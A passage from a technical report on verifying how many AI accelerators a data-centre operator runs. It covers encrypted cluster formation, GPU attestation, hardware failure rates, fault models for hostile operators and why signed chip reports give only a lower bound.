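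O'Gara and colleagues explain why it is difficult to give the job instead to equipment that can monitor the whole cluster. A server's main processor can detect its own network connections but may have no information about the rest of the cluster, and network cards and switches detect only the devices plugged directly into them. Management software has information about the whole cluster, but it runs on the operator's machines, and it is unclear whether anybody could make it hard to tamper with.

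### Encrypted cluster formation

A more complete design comes from work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Petrie and colleagues propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure together with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which handles everything that goes in or out. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give seven steps by which these processors could form a cluster:

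1. Somebody, in practice probably the operator, declares a graph of which chips will send data to which, with a unique identifier for each chip.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the graph and lists the chips it has to send data to.
3. It obtains those chips' public keys. In the centrally approved version, it asks an outside governance system for permission, and receives a certificate of approval along with the keys. In the decentralised version, it looks the keys up in a table stored on the device.
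4. It generates a random session key, which will encrypt everything it sends.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key, and can check that they have approval to communicate with the sender.
7. They load the session key into the hardware that decrypts incoming data.

If each chip exchanges data with eight others, chip 1 creates one session key, sends out eight copies of it, and holds eight more keys for the data it receives.

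Encrypted cluster formation prevents a chip from taking part in the cluster's work unless the operator declares it, which signed reports alone can't do. Suppose the declared graph contains chips 1 to 990. If the verifier has only signed reports, the operator can leave chip 995 off the member list and still use it fully in training, because the other chips' work doesn't depend on the list. With encrypted cluster formation, the operator can still copy every message to chip 995 over a cable, but the chip can't read them because it has no session key and no member will give it one. It can't contribute results either, because the members reject any data that they can't authenticate with a key they have loaded.

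The protection fails if any route out of the chip is unencrypted. O'Gara and colleagues warn that data could pass between chips through the host's main processor, although this would slow training. Network switches that do more than forward data also have to join the cluster, so the roster would have to cover them as well as the accelerators. Some switches add up results in transit, and Petrie and Aarne note that such a switch would need its own guarantee processor to decrypt the data, add it up and encrypt the result.

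Encryption on this scale seems feasible. NVLink, the fast connection between NVIDIA's GPUs, carries 900 GB a second on an H100. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of it would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power. They estimate about half a per cent for PCIe, the slower connection to the host and the wider network. A processor too weak for this could authenticate a random sample of the traffic instead.

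### Central approval or a local table

What a verifier gets depends heavily on which version of step 3 is used. Petrie and Aarne point out that central approval could require every cluster to report its configuration before starting work. It would also avoid some slow public-key calculations in very large clusters. The table compares the two versions, and most of its entries are inferences from the seven steps.

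| | Central approval | Local table of keys |
|---|---|---|
| Who outside the data centre learns the cluster's size? | The approving body | Nobody |
| Can anybody refuse a cluster that is too large? | Yes | Only if the chips have a further rule about size |
| Can chips 991 to 1,000 form their own cluster unnoticed? | No | Yes |
| Can a new cluster start while the outside connection is down? | No | Yes |

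The local table shows only that a key belongs to a genuine device, so it keeps out impostors but doesn't limit how many genuine chips can join. Petrie and Aarne expect the manufacturer to supply the table in most cases. For an agreement between states, they suggest that each party monitoring the factories publish its own table, so that anyone can compare the tables. A manufacturer or state that invented keys for nonexistent chips would then have to get the same false entries into every table.

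A central approver still has to count a cluster's chips correctly. In step 3, each chip requests approval only for the chips it will send data to. In the earlier ring of 1,000 chips, the approver would receive 1,000 requests, each for 500 partners. Each request is within a cap of 500, so the approver has to combine the requests to find that all the chips belong to one cluster. With the local table, nobody can do this.

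Petrie and Aarne let the approver attach time and bandwidth limits. A time limit would make each approval a view that expires. Several governments could share the role of approver. For operating licences, Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring signatures from all or a majority of a set of governments, and several states could keep a roster jointly in a similar way.

### Replacing a chip, and trusting one

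The seven steps describe how a cluster starts. If a chip fails later, the operator would presumably declare a new graph and run the steps again, and the chips would need new keys as well as a new list. For example, if the operator reports that chip 12 has broken and deletes it from the graph, chip 12 still has the session keys it received from each chip that sent it data. If it is actually working, it can keep reading what those chips send until they change their keys. Eight chips have to generate new session keys if each chip has eight partners, and all 989 remaining chips have to if every chip sends data to every other.

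An agreement protocol among 990 chips can tolerate 329 compromised chips, but a single compromised chip is enough to break a rule that only members take part. Chip 300 can decrypt the data its partners send it, so an operator who controls chip 300 can pass that data to chips 991 to 1,000 and bring their results back. The hidden chips can contribute only as much as chip 300's own connections allow, but the operator has to break open only one chip instead of ten.

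Petrie and Aarne point out a second danger. AI workloads often send the same data to many chips, so a sender uses the same session key for all its recipients. If chip 300 receives data from chip 1, it holds chip 1's session key and can send false messages in chip 1's name to the other recipients. Unlike a signature, a session key doesn't show which of its holders wrote a message. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip occasionally use its private key to sign a summary of what it has sent. Chip 1's recipients would then discover the forgery at the next signature, though they might already have used the false data.

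None of this is close to general use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that flexHEG hardware built into the accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer started serious work on it. They think replacing the network card, a separate component that an operator can swap, would be quicker. But large cloud companies have already built their own network hardware and encryption, so changing them would be costly.

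### One project in several clusters

All these designs control which chips can exchange data, but they don't show what the data is for. An operator could declare two clusters of 495 chips, each with its own approved list, and have both contribute to the same model. Both lists would be accurate, but neither would show the project's total size. The more independently the clusters can work, the less a limit on cluster size restricts the operator.

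Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, report a small test of how independently servers can work. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on two servers, each with two A100 GPUs. The servers exchanged about 2 GB a second in ordinary training, and about 10 KB a second when the GPUs only answered users' requests. Training with DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains on its own and the two combine their results at intervals, here every 500 steps, reduced the total data exchanged from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB.

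Their alarm, set at 1 MB a second, still detected the second run, because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 MB a second. Capping the link at 1 MB a second would instead slow training down. The 10 TB sent in ordinary training takes about an hour and a half at 2 GB a second, but would take 116 days under the cap. The 100 GB sent in the low-communication version would take 28 hours. By this rough calculation, the cap would slow ordinary training more than a thousandfold, but the low-communication version only about twentyfold. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that four GPUs are a poor guide to production clusters. They also call their monitoring trivial to deceive, because the software runs on the operator's own servers.

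Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes more restricted pods for use during an agreed slowdown in AI development. Each pod would have only the memory, storage and outside bandwidth it needs to serve models up to a fixed size. This would limit what each pod can do while depending less heavily on one measurement.

Some ways of dividing work among chips need hardly any communication. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a system of several neural networks, called experts, each of which handles some of the inputs. The chips training one expert cannot easily detect that others exist. Petrie and colleagues expect smaller experts to perform worse, and they suggest stricter limits to allow for such systems, along with reports to regulators about every training run. A verifier that keeps a roster should therefore add up all of an operator's chips as well as check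 each cluster against a cap.

Network taps could also provide evidence about exchanges between clusters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every link between a data centre and the outside world. The taps hash all the traffic. The verifier keeps the hashes, while the operator keeps the data and must be able to show later that its declared work accounts for that data. If the operator misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting the misreporting.

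Any training results exchanged between clusters in different buildings would have to pass through these taps. The taps would also make an undeclared chip less useful, because the operator would have to explain any results that left the building. But the design doesn't reveal the chip itself. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave undeclared hardware to other methods and assume that somebody monitors the site for hidden connections. Taps on the outside links would also miss data exchanged between two clusters in the same building, so detecting it would require further taps on the internal network.

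### What an NVIDIA GPU signs

The attestation that operators can already buy comes from a feature called confidential computing, which NVIDIA introduced for GPUs with the H100. Its purpose is to protect a cloud customer's data from the company that runs the servers. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, which the host can't read, and checks the GPU before sending it anything. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reconstructs the check on an H100 in detail:

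1. The verifier, a program in the customer's virtual machine, collects a chain of five certificates. The chain leads from NVIDIA's root certificate to one for the individual GPU, and from there to one for the key that signs its reports.
2. It replaces the root certificate with its own trusted copy, checks all the signatures, and asks an NVIDIA online service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
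3. It requests the attestation report, which contains 64 records. Each holds a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
4. It downloads NVIDIA's list of correct values for that version of the firmware and driver, and compares them with the report.

A roster built from these reports should identify each GPU by the permanent identity key that NVIDIA burns into it during manufacture, not by the key that signs its reports. The GPU derives the signing key from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, so chip 12 may sign with a new key after a firmware update. A verifier that counted signing keys could then count chip 12 twice.

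The check also relies on NVIDIA's online services for the list of revoked certificates and the correct values. This is convenient for a cloud customer, but a state that distrusted NVIDIA or the US government would want to keep its own copies of both.

A more basic difficulty is that the design protects a customer from a host, but the operator of an AI cluster may be both. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, NVIDIA assumes that the host can detach a GPU, assign it to another customer or physically remove it. The design protects the customer's data in these cases but doesn't try to keep the GPU available, so an operator could hide a chip by detaching it. The design also doesn't cover attackers who open the chip's package to probe inside.

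For GPUs that can't sign reports, Alpay and Alpay propose a substitute. Their program measures how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different regions of its memory, and uses the pattern as a fingerprint. The pattern barely changed during six hours at full load. In their test, the fingerprint distinguished two GPUs of different models. For chips of the same model, like those in the running example, they rely on earlier research. The "topology" in their paper's title is the layout inside one chip, so the fingerprint doesn't show what the chip is connected to.

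### Several GPUs in one confidential group

At first, NVIDIA's confidential computing worked with only one GPU at a time. A later mode for H100-generation servers gave a single customer a whole group of GPUs, but left the data on NVLink unencrypted for speed. In April 2026, Ansari cited the 2025 report by Petrie and colleagues and wrote that confidential computing didn't support work on several GPUs, but this was out of date by then.

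*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, May 2026) reports tests on a server with eight B300 GPUs, from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. The GPUs exchange data through switches, and a host program called the Fabric Manager divides the GPUs into partitions. This server had 15 possible partitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four each, four with two each, and eight with one each. Each customer gets a partition, which takes 10 to 20 seconds to activate.

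Yin and Wang measured a transfer rate of 510 GB a second from one GPU to the other in a two-GPU partition, with confidential computing on and the driver reporting that NVLink encryption was active. With NVLink off, the software fell back on a route that carried only about 10 MB a second. They also ran two such partitions at once, and each customer could see only its own two GPUs.

The results for larger partitions are less certain. Partitions of four GPUs started up and reported healthy connections, but Yin and Wang didn't run computing workloads on them. A bug that left out-of-date information in the Fabric Manager prevented the eight-GPU workload tests. Most of the B300 results are single measurements because the researchers had limited time with the server. They didn't test rack-scale systems such as NVIDIA's NVL72, in which NVLink connects 72 GPUs, or the network between servers.

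As a membership protocol, this is very centralised. The Fabric Manager proposes the partition, approves it and programs the switches to match. It can't form partitions of arbitrary size, so if one of eight GPUs fails, the largest partition the other seven can form has four. The bug with out-of-date information is also a familiar membership problem, in which part of a system still acts on an old view.

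The Fabric Manager belongs to the host, and Yin and Wang identify this as the main gap in the evidence. A customer can verify its virtual machine and the GPUs' attestation reports and confidential mode, and can see the state of the connections from inside the virtual machine. It can't verify which version of the Fabric Manager set up the partition, how the Fabric Manager was configured, or where the switches are programmed to send data. Yin and Wang suggest running the Fabric Manager in a virtual machine that customers can attest, and signing the switches' routing information.

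The gap is more serious for a verifier than for a customer. A customer mainly wants to keep strangers from reading its data, and encryption helps with that whatever route the data takes. A verifier wants to know whether the eight reports it received came from one group of eight, from two groups of four, or from GPUs that also work with others that haven't reported. The operator's software sets the grouping, and nothing in the signed evidence confirms it.

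### Statements about oneself and about neighbours

The H100's report is a self-statement that gives the chip's identity and the firmware it is running. A neighbour-statement would also list the other chips it had exchanged data with over some period, such as the past week. Petrie and colleagues envisage something similar for flexHEGs, whose guarantee processors could keep detailed logs of what they had sent to which other chips.

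In the earlier example, chip 990's signed list of partners revealed the undeclared chip 991. The same idea gives a test for the whole roster. Let R be the roster and N(i) the set of partners that chip i lists. The verifier checks that

N(i) ⊆ R for every chip i in R

In words, each chip on the roster names only partners that are also on the roster. If the chips' statements are true and complete, no chip outside the roster exchanged data directly with a chip on it. The table shows where this helps.

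| Situation | Self-statements only | With neighbour-statements |
|---|---|---|
| Chip 400 signs its report in another building | It appears to be present | No chip in the cluster names it |
| Chip 995 works with chip 990, but the host blocks its report | No sign of chip 995 | Chip 990 names it |
| Chip 300's key is stolen, and its list omits chip 20 | No sign of a problem | Chip 20's list contradicts it |
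| Chip 300's key is stolen, and its list omits chip 995 | No sign of chip 995 | No sign of chip 995 |
| Chips 991 to 1,000 work only with one another | No sign of them | No sign of them |

The first row is also useful to honest operators. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an operator might want to show that all the chips it bought for a data centre are connected to one another, to prove it hasn't diverted any. A chip in another city couldn't exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second with its supposed neighbours.

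A newer GPU that encrypts data for a partner must hold a key for that partner, so it could make a neighbour-statement by signing a list of the keys it has used. The list is only as reliable as the way the GPU obtained the keys. In encrypted cluster formation, the guarantee processor encrypts its session key for one particular chip, whose public key it has looked up, so it knows which chip can read the data. If the customer's virtual machine handed out the keys instead, an operator that was its own customer could give one partner's key to an extra GPU. The other GPUs would then sign accurate lists of their keys that did not include the extra GPU.

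## As of 2026: which fault model fits chips whose operator may be hostile

The value of signed evidence, such as a neighbour-statement, depends on what can go wrong with the chips that produce it. Accelerators break down through nobody's fault often enough that an operator could plausibly blame a breakdown for a missing chip. Since 2024, several companies have published enough data to estimate how many missing chips breakdowns could explain.

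### How chips fail when nobody cheats

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 GPUs. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions, and faults in the GPUs' main memory caused another 72. A single failure could stop the whole job because the GPUs worked in lockstep.

Newer clusters fail at broadly similar rates. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. They put the rate for 100,000 GPUs at one failure every 18 minutes. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs in late 2025. The table converts these figures to a common scale, assuming Meta's newer servers hold eight GPUs each.

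| Cluster | Unexpected failures a day per 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 0.47 |
| Later Meta job, about 32,000 GPUs | 0.29 |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs | 0.80 |
| Lablup's cluster, 504 GPUs | 0.61 |

The companies counted slightly different things. Meta's totals include software bugs, for example, and Lablup's include servers that only slowed down. Still, the operator of a 1,000-chip cluster can expect a failure every one to three days.

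Many failures are plain stops, which the theory calls crashes, although a real chip usually comes back after a reboot or a repair. Hangs, in which the job stops making progress but no machine reports an error, are harder to classify. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 5,506 hangs in three months, about a tenth of all incidents. The communication software may wait 30 or 60 minutes before it gives up. Even then, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) notes that the machine that times out may be healthy, because some other machine never joined the exchange. Engineers face this old problem of telling a dead machine from a slow one even when they own every machine involved.

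Silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong result without raising an error, is the accidental form of a Byzantine fault. Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to it. In the later job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors or silent corruption to seven servers. Google's Gemini training encountered silent data corruption every week or two, according to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026). Healthy chips spread the damage when they combine the wrong result with their own. Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of testing to find the machines behind one such fault.

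*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta looks for faulty AMD GPUs. The software repeats a step to see whether the result changes, then compares results among all the GPUs in a server. If one GPU's result differs from all the others, the system takes the server out of service. This works because accidental faults aren't coordinated, and two faulty GPUs will hardly ever give the same wrong answer. The theorems on Byzantine faults allow for faulty machines that coordinate their wrong answers, so their requirements are stricter than accidental faults call for.

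The table matches these failures to fault classes. The last column is an inference about a chip whose root of trust is separate from the parts that failed.

| Failure | Fault class | Would the chip still sign a challenge? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU drops off its server's internal connection | Crash, until somebody repairs it | No |
| Link between two GPUs fails | Omission | Yes, if the host can still reach it |
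| Job hangs | Crash or omission, and at first nobody can tell which | Perhaps |
| Chip runs slowly | None without a deadline, omission with one | Yes, perhaps late |
| Chip computes wrong results | Byzantine | Yes |

Only the fault in the top row clearly removes a chip from the roster. A chip with a faulty arithmetic unit can still prove that it is present, but its meter readings may be wrong if the same unit calculates them.

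### How many chips are normally missing

The average number of chips missing at any moment is

failures per day × chips removed by each failure × days out of service

A failure often removes more than one chip. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) studies Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois where staff reset a whole server even if only one of its GPUs has failed. If the 1,000 chips in the running example sit in 125 servers of eight, each failure removes eight chips.

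Times out of service vary much more than failure rates. In the cluster of about 2,000 newly introduced accelerators described in *SIGMA* (2025), detecting a fault and testing the machine that came back took 55.5 hours on average in March 2025 and about five hours by August. Both figures assume that a replacement was available at once. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), a simulator of cluster failures, uses three days as an illustrative value for a manual repair. Even after a quick fix, a server has to pass a test lasting 2 to 2.5 hours before it returns to work, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

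| Time out of service | Missing chips at 0.3 failures a day | Missing chips at 0.8 failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 55.5 hours | 6 | 15 |
| 3 days | 7 | 19 |

These estimates may be too high, because some interruptions don't remove any hardware. *Leto* (2026) cites data showing that restarting the software on the same machines resolved 22.7 per cent of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs and 73 per cent in a study of 256 GPUs.

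For a roster of individual chips, they may also be too low. If technicians replace chip 12 within five hours, the cluster is back to full strength, but chip 12 may spend weeks with the manufacturer. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If that rate applied to single chips and every repair took two weeks, between 9 and 23 of the 1,000 chips would be away at any time.

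Direct measurements of availability vary just as widely. Delta's servers were available 99.5 per cent of the time, at which rate five of every 1,000 chips would be missing. The cluster in *SIGMA* rose from 86.3 per cent availability in March 2025 to 97.8 per cent in July, at which rates 137 and then 22 of every 1,000 would be missing.

Suppose the operator admits to owning chips 991 to 1,000 but says they have broken down. If five other chips really had broken down, the total of 15 missing would be three times what Delta's record predicts. In the *SIGMA* cluster, the ten chips would have gone unnoticed among the 137 missing in March, and might have gone unquestioned in July. The number of missing chips also grows with the size of the cluster. At July's rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 2,200 missing, more than the whole *SIGMA* cluster contained.

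A verifier could check how long each chip is missing as well as how many are missing. Most real breakdowns last hours or days, so ten chips that are silent for six months should stand out. But the operator could silence a different ten every two days and still hide ten chips' worth of computing all year. It could also keep the same chips silent and claim they are unreliable, which is plausible because failures do cluster in a few machines. At Lablup, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job.

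Honest operators also set aside machines that work. Lablup says it excludes some machines as a precaution, not only for confirmed faults. ByteDance removes a whole group of suspect machines rather than spend time finding the faulty one. The operator's error logs can't establish whether a chip was broken, because the GPU driver writes them on the host, where a hostile operator can edit them. Slow machines may leave no error code.

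These data are a poor basis for any fixed allowance for missing chips. The normal number missing differs by a factor of more than 20 between Delta and the early *SIGMA* cluster, and it keeps changing as repairs improve. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated diagnosis cut downtime on Google's GPU machines by 18.3 per cent. An allowance would also reward operators for reducing failures and hiding the improvement. If a verifier tolerated 20 missing chips and only five had failed, the operator could conceal 15.

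### Five cases

The conclusions a verifier can draw from a set of replies depend on the operator's intentions and the state of the chips. The table lists five cases. Its fourth column applies to 1,000 chips that keep their own member list under partial synchrony, and its limits come from the theorems on agreement and on platforms.

| Case | Operator's powers | Fitting model | Faults the chips' own agreement survives | What a verifier may infer |
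|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest operator | Repairs and replaces chips, and reports on them truthfully | Crash and omission faults, with occasional accidental Byzantine ones | 499 stopped or silent chips, or 333 if they may also send wrong messages | Chips that answered were present, and silent ones have probably failed |
| Hostile operator, intact chips | Can silence, delay or isolate any chip, but can't sign for it | Omission faults at the operator's command | 499 silent chips, a number the operator can exceed at will to stall the group | Chips that answered were present, and silence shows nothing |
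| A few compromised chips | Can also sign anything in those chips' names | Byzantine faults for those chips, omission faults for the rest | 333 | The number of valid reports, minus the number of compromised keys, is a minimum |
| Compromised chip family | Can sign for every chip of the design | Platform fault | None | Nothing from those chips' signatures |
| Operator that cheats only if unlikely to be caught | Any of the above | Covert adversary | No fixed number | Cheating is unlikely where it wouldn't pay |

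The verifier can't tell from the messages which row applies, since dead chips and silenced ones leave identical logs. A hardware flaw can also move a cluster from the second row to the fourth without any visible change. Mishra and colleagues call the time between a flaw's discovery and its repair a "huge window of opportunity" for attackers. If a manufacturer announces in December that attackers could have extracted keys since June, the verifier also has to reconsider every roster since June.

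The compromised family comes in two versions, which allow different numbers of false entries. An operator that can extract a key from any chip it holds can sign for chips it once owned, including those it has sold. Someone who steals the key the manufacturer uses to certify new chips can invent chips. A verifier with its own copy of the manufacturer's list of public keys could reject the invented chips but not the sold ones.

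### Operators that fear being caught

The fault models from distributed computing mostly ignore motives. A Byzantine machine does the most damaging thing possible, whether or not it benefits. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues accounted for motives in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (2005), whose model is named for its three kinds of participant. Byzantine participants may do anything, altruistic ones follow the protocol even when it is against their interest, and rational ones depart from it whenever they benefit. The designer has to limit the number of Byzantine participants and make following the protocol the best choice for the rational ones.

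The model was meant for services whose users run their own machines, such as people who store backups for one another. It fits a single cluster poorly, because 1,000 chips with one operator are one rational participant. It is a much better fit for the states that keep a shared record. Each controls its own machine, and most would presumably sign honest rosters if refusing to sign hurt them more than it helped.

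The covert adversary in Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007) is closer to a data-centre operator, because it is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. Aumann and Lindell studied how parties can compute a joint result from secret inputs, and required protocols to catch any cheating with at least some probability ε, which they call the deterrence factor.

Applied to a roster, let G be what the operator gains from cheating undetected and P what it loses if caught. On average, cheating doesn't pay if

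εP > (1 − ε)G, which is the same as ε > G / (G + P)

If the penalty is nine times the gain, a detection probability just over 10 per cent is enough.

Random inspections can reach that level with fairly little effort. Suppose the ten undeclared chips are in the last two of the 125 servers. An inspector who opens 12 servers at random has about an 18 per cent chance of opening at least one of those two, which is enough to deter the operator if the penalty is more than about four and a half times the gain. Checking claims of breakdown is more efficient. If an operator reports 20 chips as dead and ten of them actually work, an inspector who asks for two at random has a 76 per cent chance of picking at least one working chip, which the operator must either hand over or fail to produce.

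These probabilities assume that the inspector can reach the right building and recognise its contents. Messages alone give a much lower ε, so a covert operator would prefer to hide chips within the normal failure rate, where even a suspicious verifier couldn't prove anything.

The distinction also affects how much protection the hardware needs. Petrie and Aarne argue that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough to deter covert adversaries. Overt adversaries don't mind being discovered, so against them the enclosure should permanently disable the accelerator before anyone can extract its keys or bypass its rules. Petrie and Aarne want this stronger protection for promises about future use, because otherwise an operator could keep its promise for a year and then openly break the hardware that enforced it. A roster of last week's chips records the past, so tamper evidence would often be enough,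 provided someone inspects the enclosures.

### Omission faults at the operator's command

For a hostile operator with intact chips, the leading candidate is a modified omission model. The usual model assumes that messages go missing for unspecified reasons and limits how many machines can be faulty. In the modified model, the operator chooses which messages go missing, and any number of machines can be affected.

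The model matches what the hardware allows, because the operator can silence any chip but can't forge its signature while the key is safe. Mishra and colleagues treat it as obvious that a hostile host can stop progress by not passing on requests. They add that a cloud provider could also crash machines, or reorder messages while the network still looked healthy. Madsen's work on business processes showed that protected software in a trusted execution environment can turn lies into omissions.

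Leinweber and Hartenstein use a related restriction in their model of a federation, where operators running unmodified software can fail their clients only by omission. Their network, however, may delay and reorder messages between machines but not drop them. An operator hiding chips won't follow that rule, so a model for the roster has to allow messages to be lost permanently.

There are three objections, and they carry different weight.

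An intact chip can sign a false statement if the host gives it false information, and the verifier is then misled just as it would be by a compromised chip. Suppose a chip's meter counts operations correctly but gets the name of the job from the host. The operator can label a tenth of a training run as customer requests, and the chip will sign an accurate count under the wrong name. A chip that takes the time from its host will likewise sign the wrong date if the host supplies one. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might even fake what a separate monitoring device reads from an accelerator's memory, because the data passes through several other components on the way.

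Relaying is also a problem. If a host forwards a challenge to a chip in another building, the model doesn't count this as a fault, because the message reached the right chip and the reply came back. But the verifier would be wrong to take the reply as evidence of where the chip was. A friendly company could even lend the operator its chips for a roll call, and the verifier would notice the same keys on both rosters only if it checked both companies.

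The third objection is that the losses are coordinated. If each chip is missing 2 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the chance that ten particular chips in ten different servers are all missing at once is about one in 100 million billion. An operator can make that happen in a minute. This rules out any statistical argument that assumes chips go silent independently, but it doesn't affect the agreement theorems, which already assume the worst choice of faulty machines. The theorems fail to apply because they need a maximum number of faulty machines, and here there is none. Coordinated losses don't prove bad intent. Delta had eight system-wide outages in about two and a half years, and one of them followed power fluctuations caused by a tornado.

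The omission model therefore holds for statements that a chip's protected part can establish by itself, such as "I hold this key and have just received this number" or a reading from a protected meter. The objection about false inputs holds for any part of a statement that came from the host, such as a job name, a date or a list of neighbours, so the verifier should treat that part as Byzantine even if the signature is valid. A designer can make the omission model cover more statements by giving the chip its own clock and direct access to the data it reports on, both of which are among Petrie and Aarne's design goals.

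### Why signed reports give only a minimum

Under the omission model, signed reports put a lower limit on the number of chips present but no useful upper limit. This result appears to be unpublished for accelerators, but it takes only a few steps to derive.

Let S be the number of different chips whose keys signed a fresh challenge during the period, and let k be the largest number of those keys that the operator could have compromised. Each of the other S − k signatures needed a real, working chip within the operator's reach. So

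chips present ≥ S − k

If 990 chips answer and the verifier believes that the operator has broken at most three, the verifier can conclude that at least 987 were present. This limit on broken chips, k, is an assumption about the hardware that the verifier cannot confirm from any message. If the operator has broken the whole family, k equals S, the number of answers, and the minimum falls to zero.

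Suppose one operator owns 990 chips, and all of them answer. Another owns 1,000 and drops every message to and from ten of them. The verifier receives the same 990 replies in both cases, so any method that calculates a maximum from the replies must give the same answer. If that answer is "at most 990", it is wrong about the second operator. The same problem arises if the second operator hides 10,000 chips. The replies therefore cannot set a maximum below the number of chips the manufacturer has ever made, minus any that other evidence places elsewhere.

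More votes or better protocols can't fix this. Neighbour-statements can help where the chips can verify their own connections, but on current NVIDIA servers the operator's software sets up the switches.

### What a maximum would also need

A maximum has to start from the supply of chips instead of their replies:

chips present ≤ chips bought on record − chips shown to be dead or gone + chips acquired off the record

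Suppose sales records link 1,000 chips to the operator. The operator shows an inspector six dead ones and proves that another company now has two others, which leaves 992. If 990 chips have answered and at most three keys are compromised, the operator has between 987 and 992 working chips, plus any it bought off the record. The verifier knows the serial numbers of the two chips that have not answered and can ask to see them.

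Each term needs its own evidence:

- The manufacturer's production and sales records have to be complete, and resales have to appear in them.
- Inspectors have to see dead chips and identify them, since a broken chip can't sign a statement that it is broken.
- Somebody has to account for what the operator's known data centres are doing, for instance by comparing their power use with the declared work.
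- Somebody also has to look for data centres that nobody has declared.
- Older accelerators that can't sign need a physical count, because they appear in no roll call.

A rule that effectively stopped unlisted chips from computing would reduce the need for some of this evidence, but a count of older chips would still be needed.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could supply much of what is missing. One is security features inside the chips. Two use outside devices, namely network taps and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues think these three could be ready soonest because they need no new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work against a few loyal accomplices. They also expect operators to be able to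 get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

Their proposals cover projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Ten hidden chips are far below that scale. But if the operator of a 100,000-chip cluster hid chips at the *SIGMA* cluster's July rate of absence, it would have about 2,200 hidden chips, enough for a project that those layers are supposed to catch.
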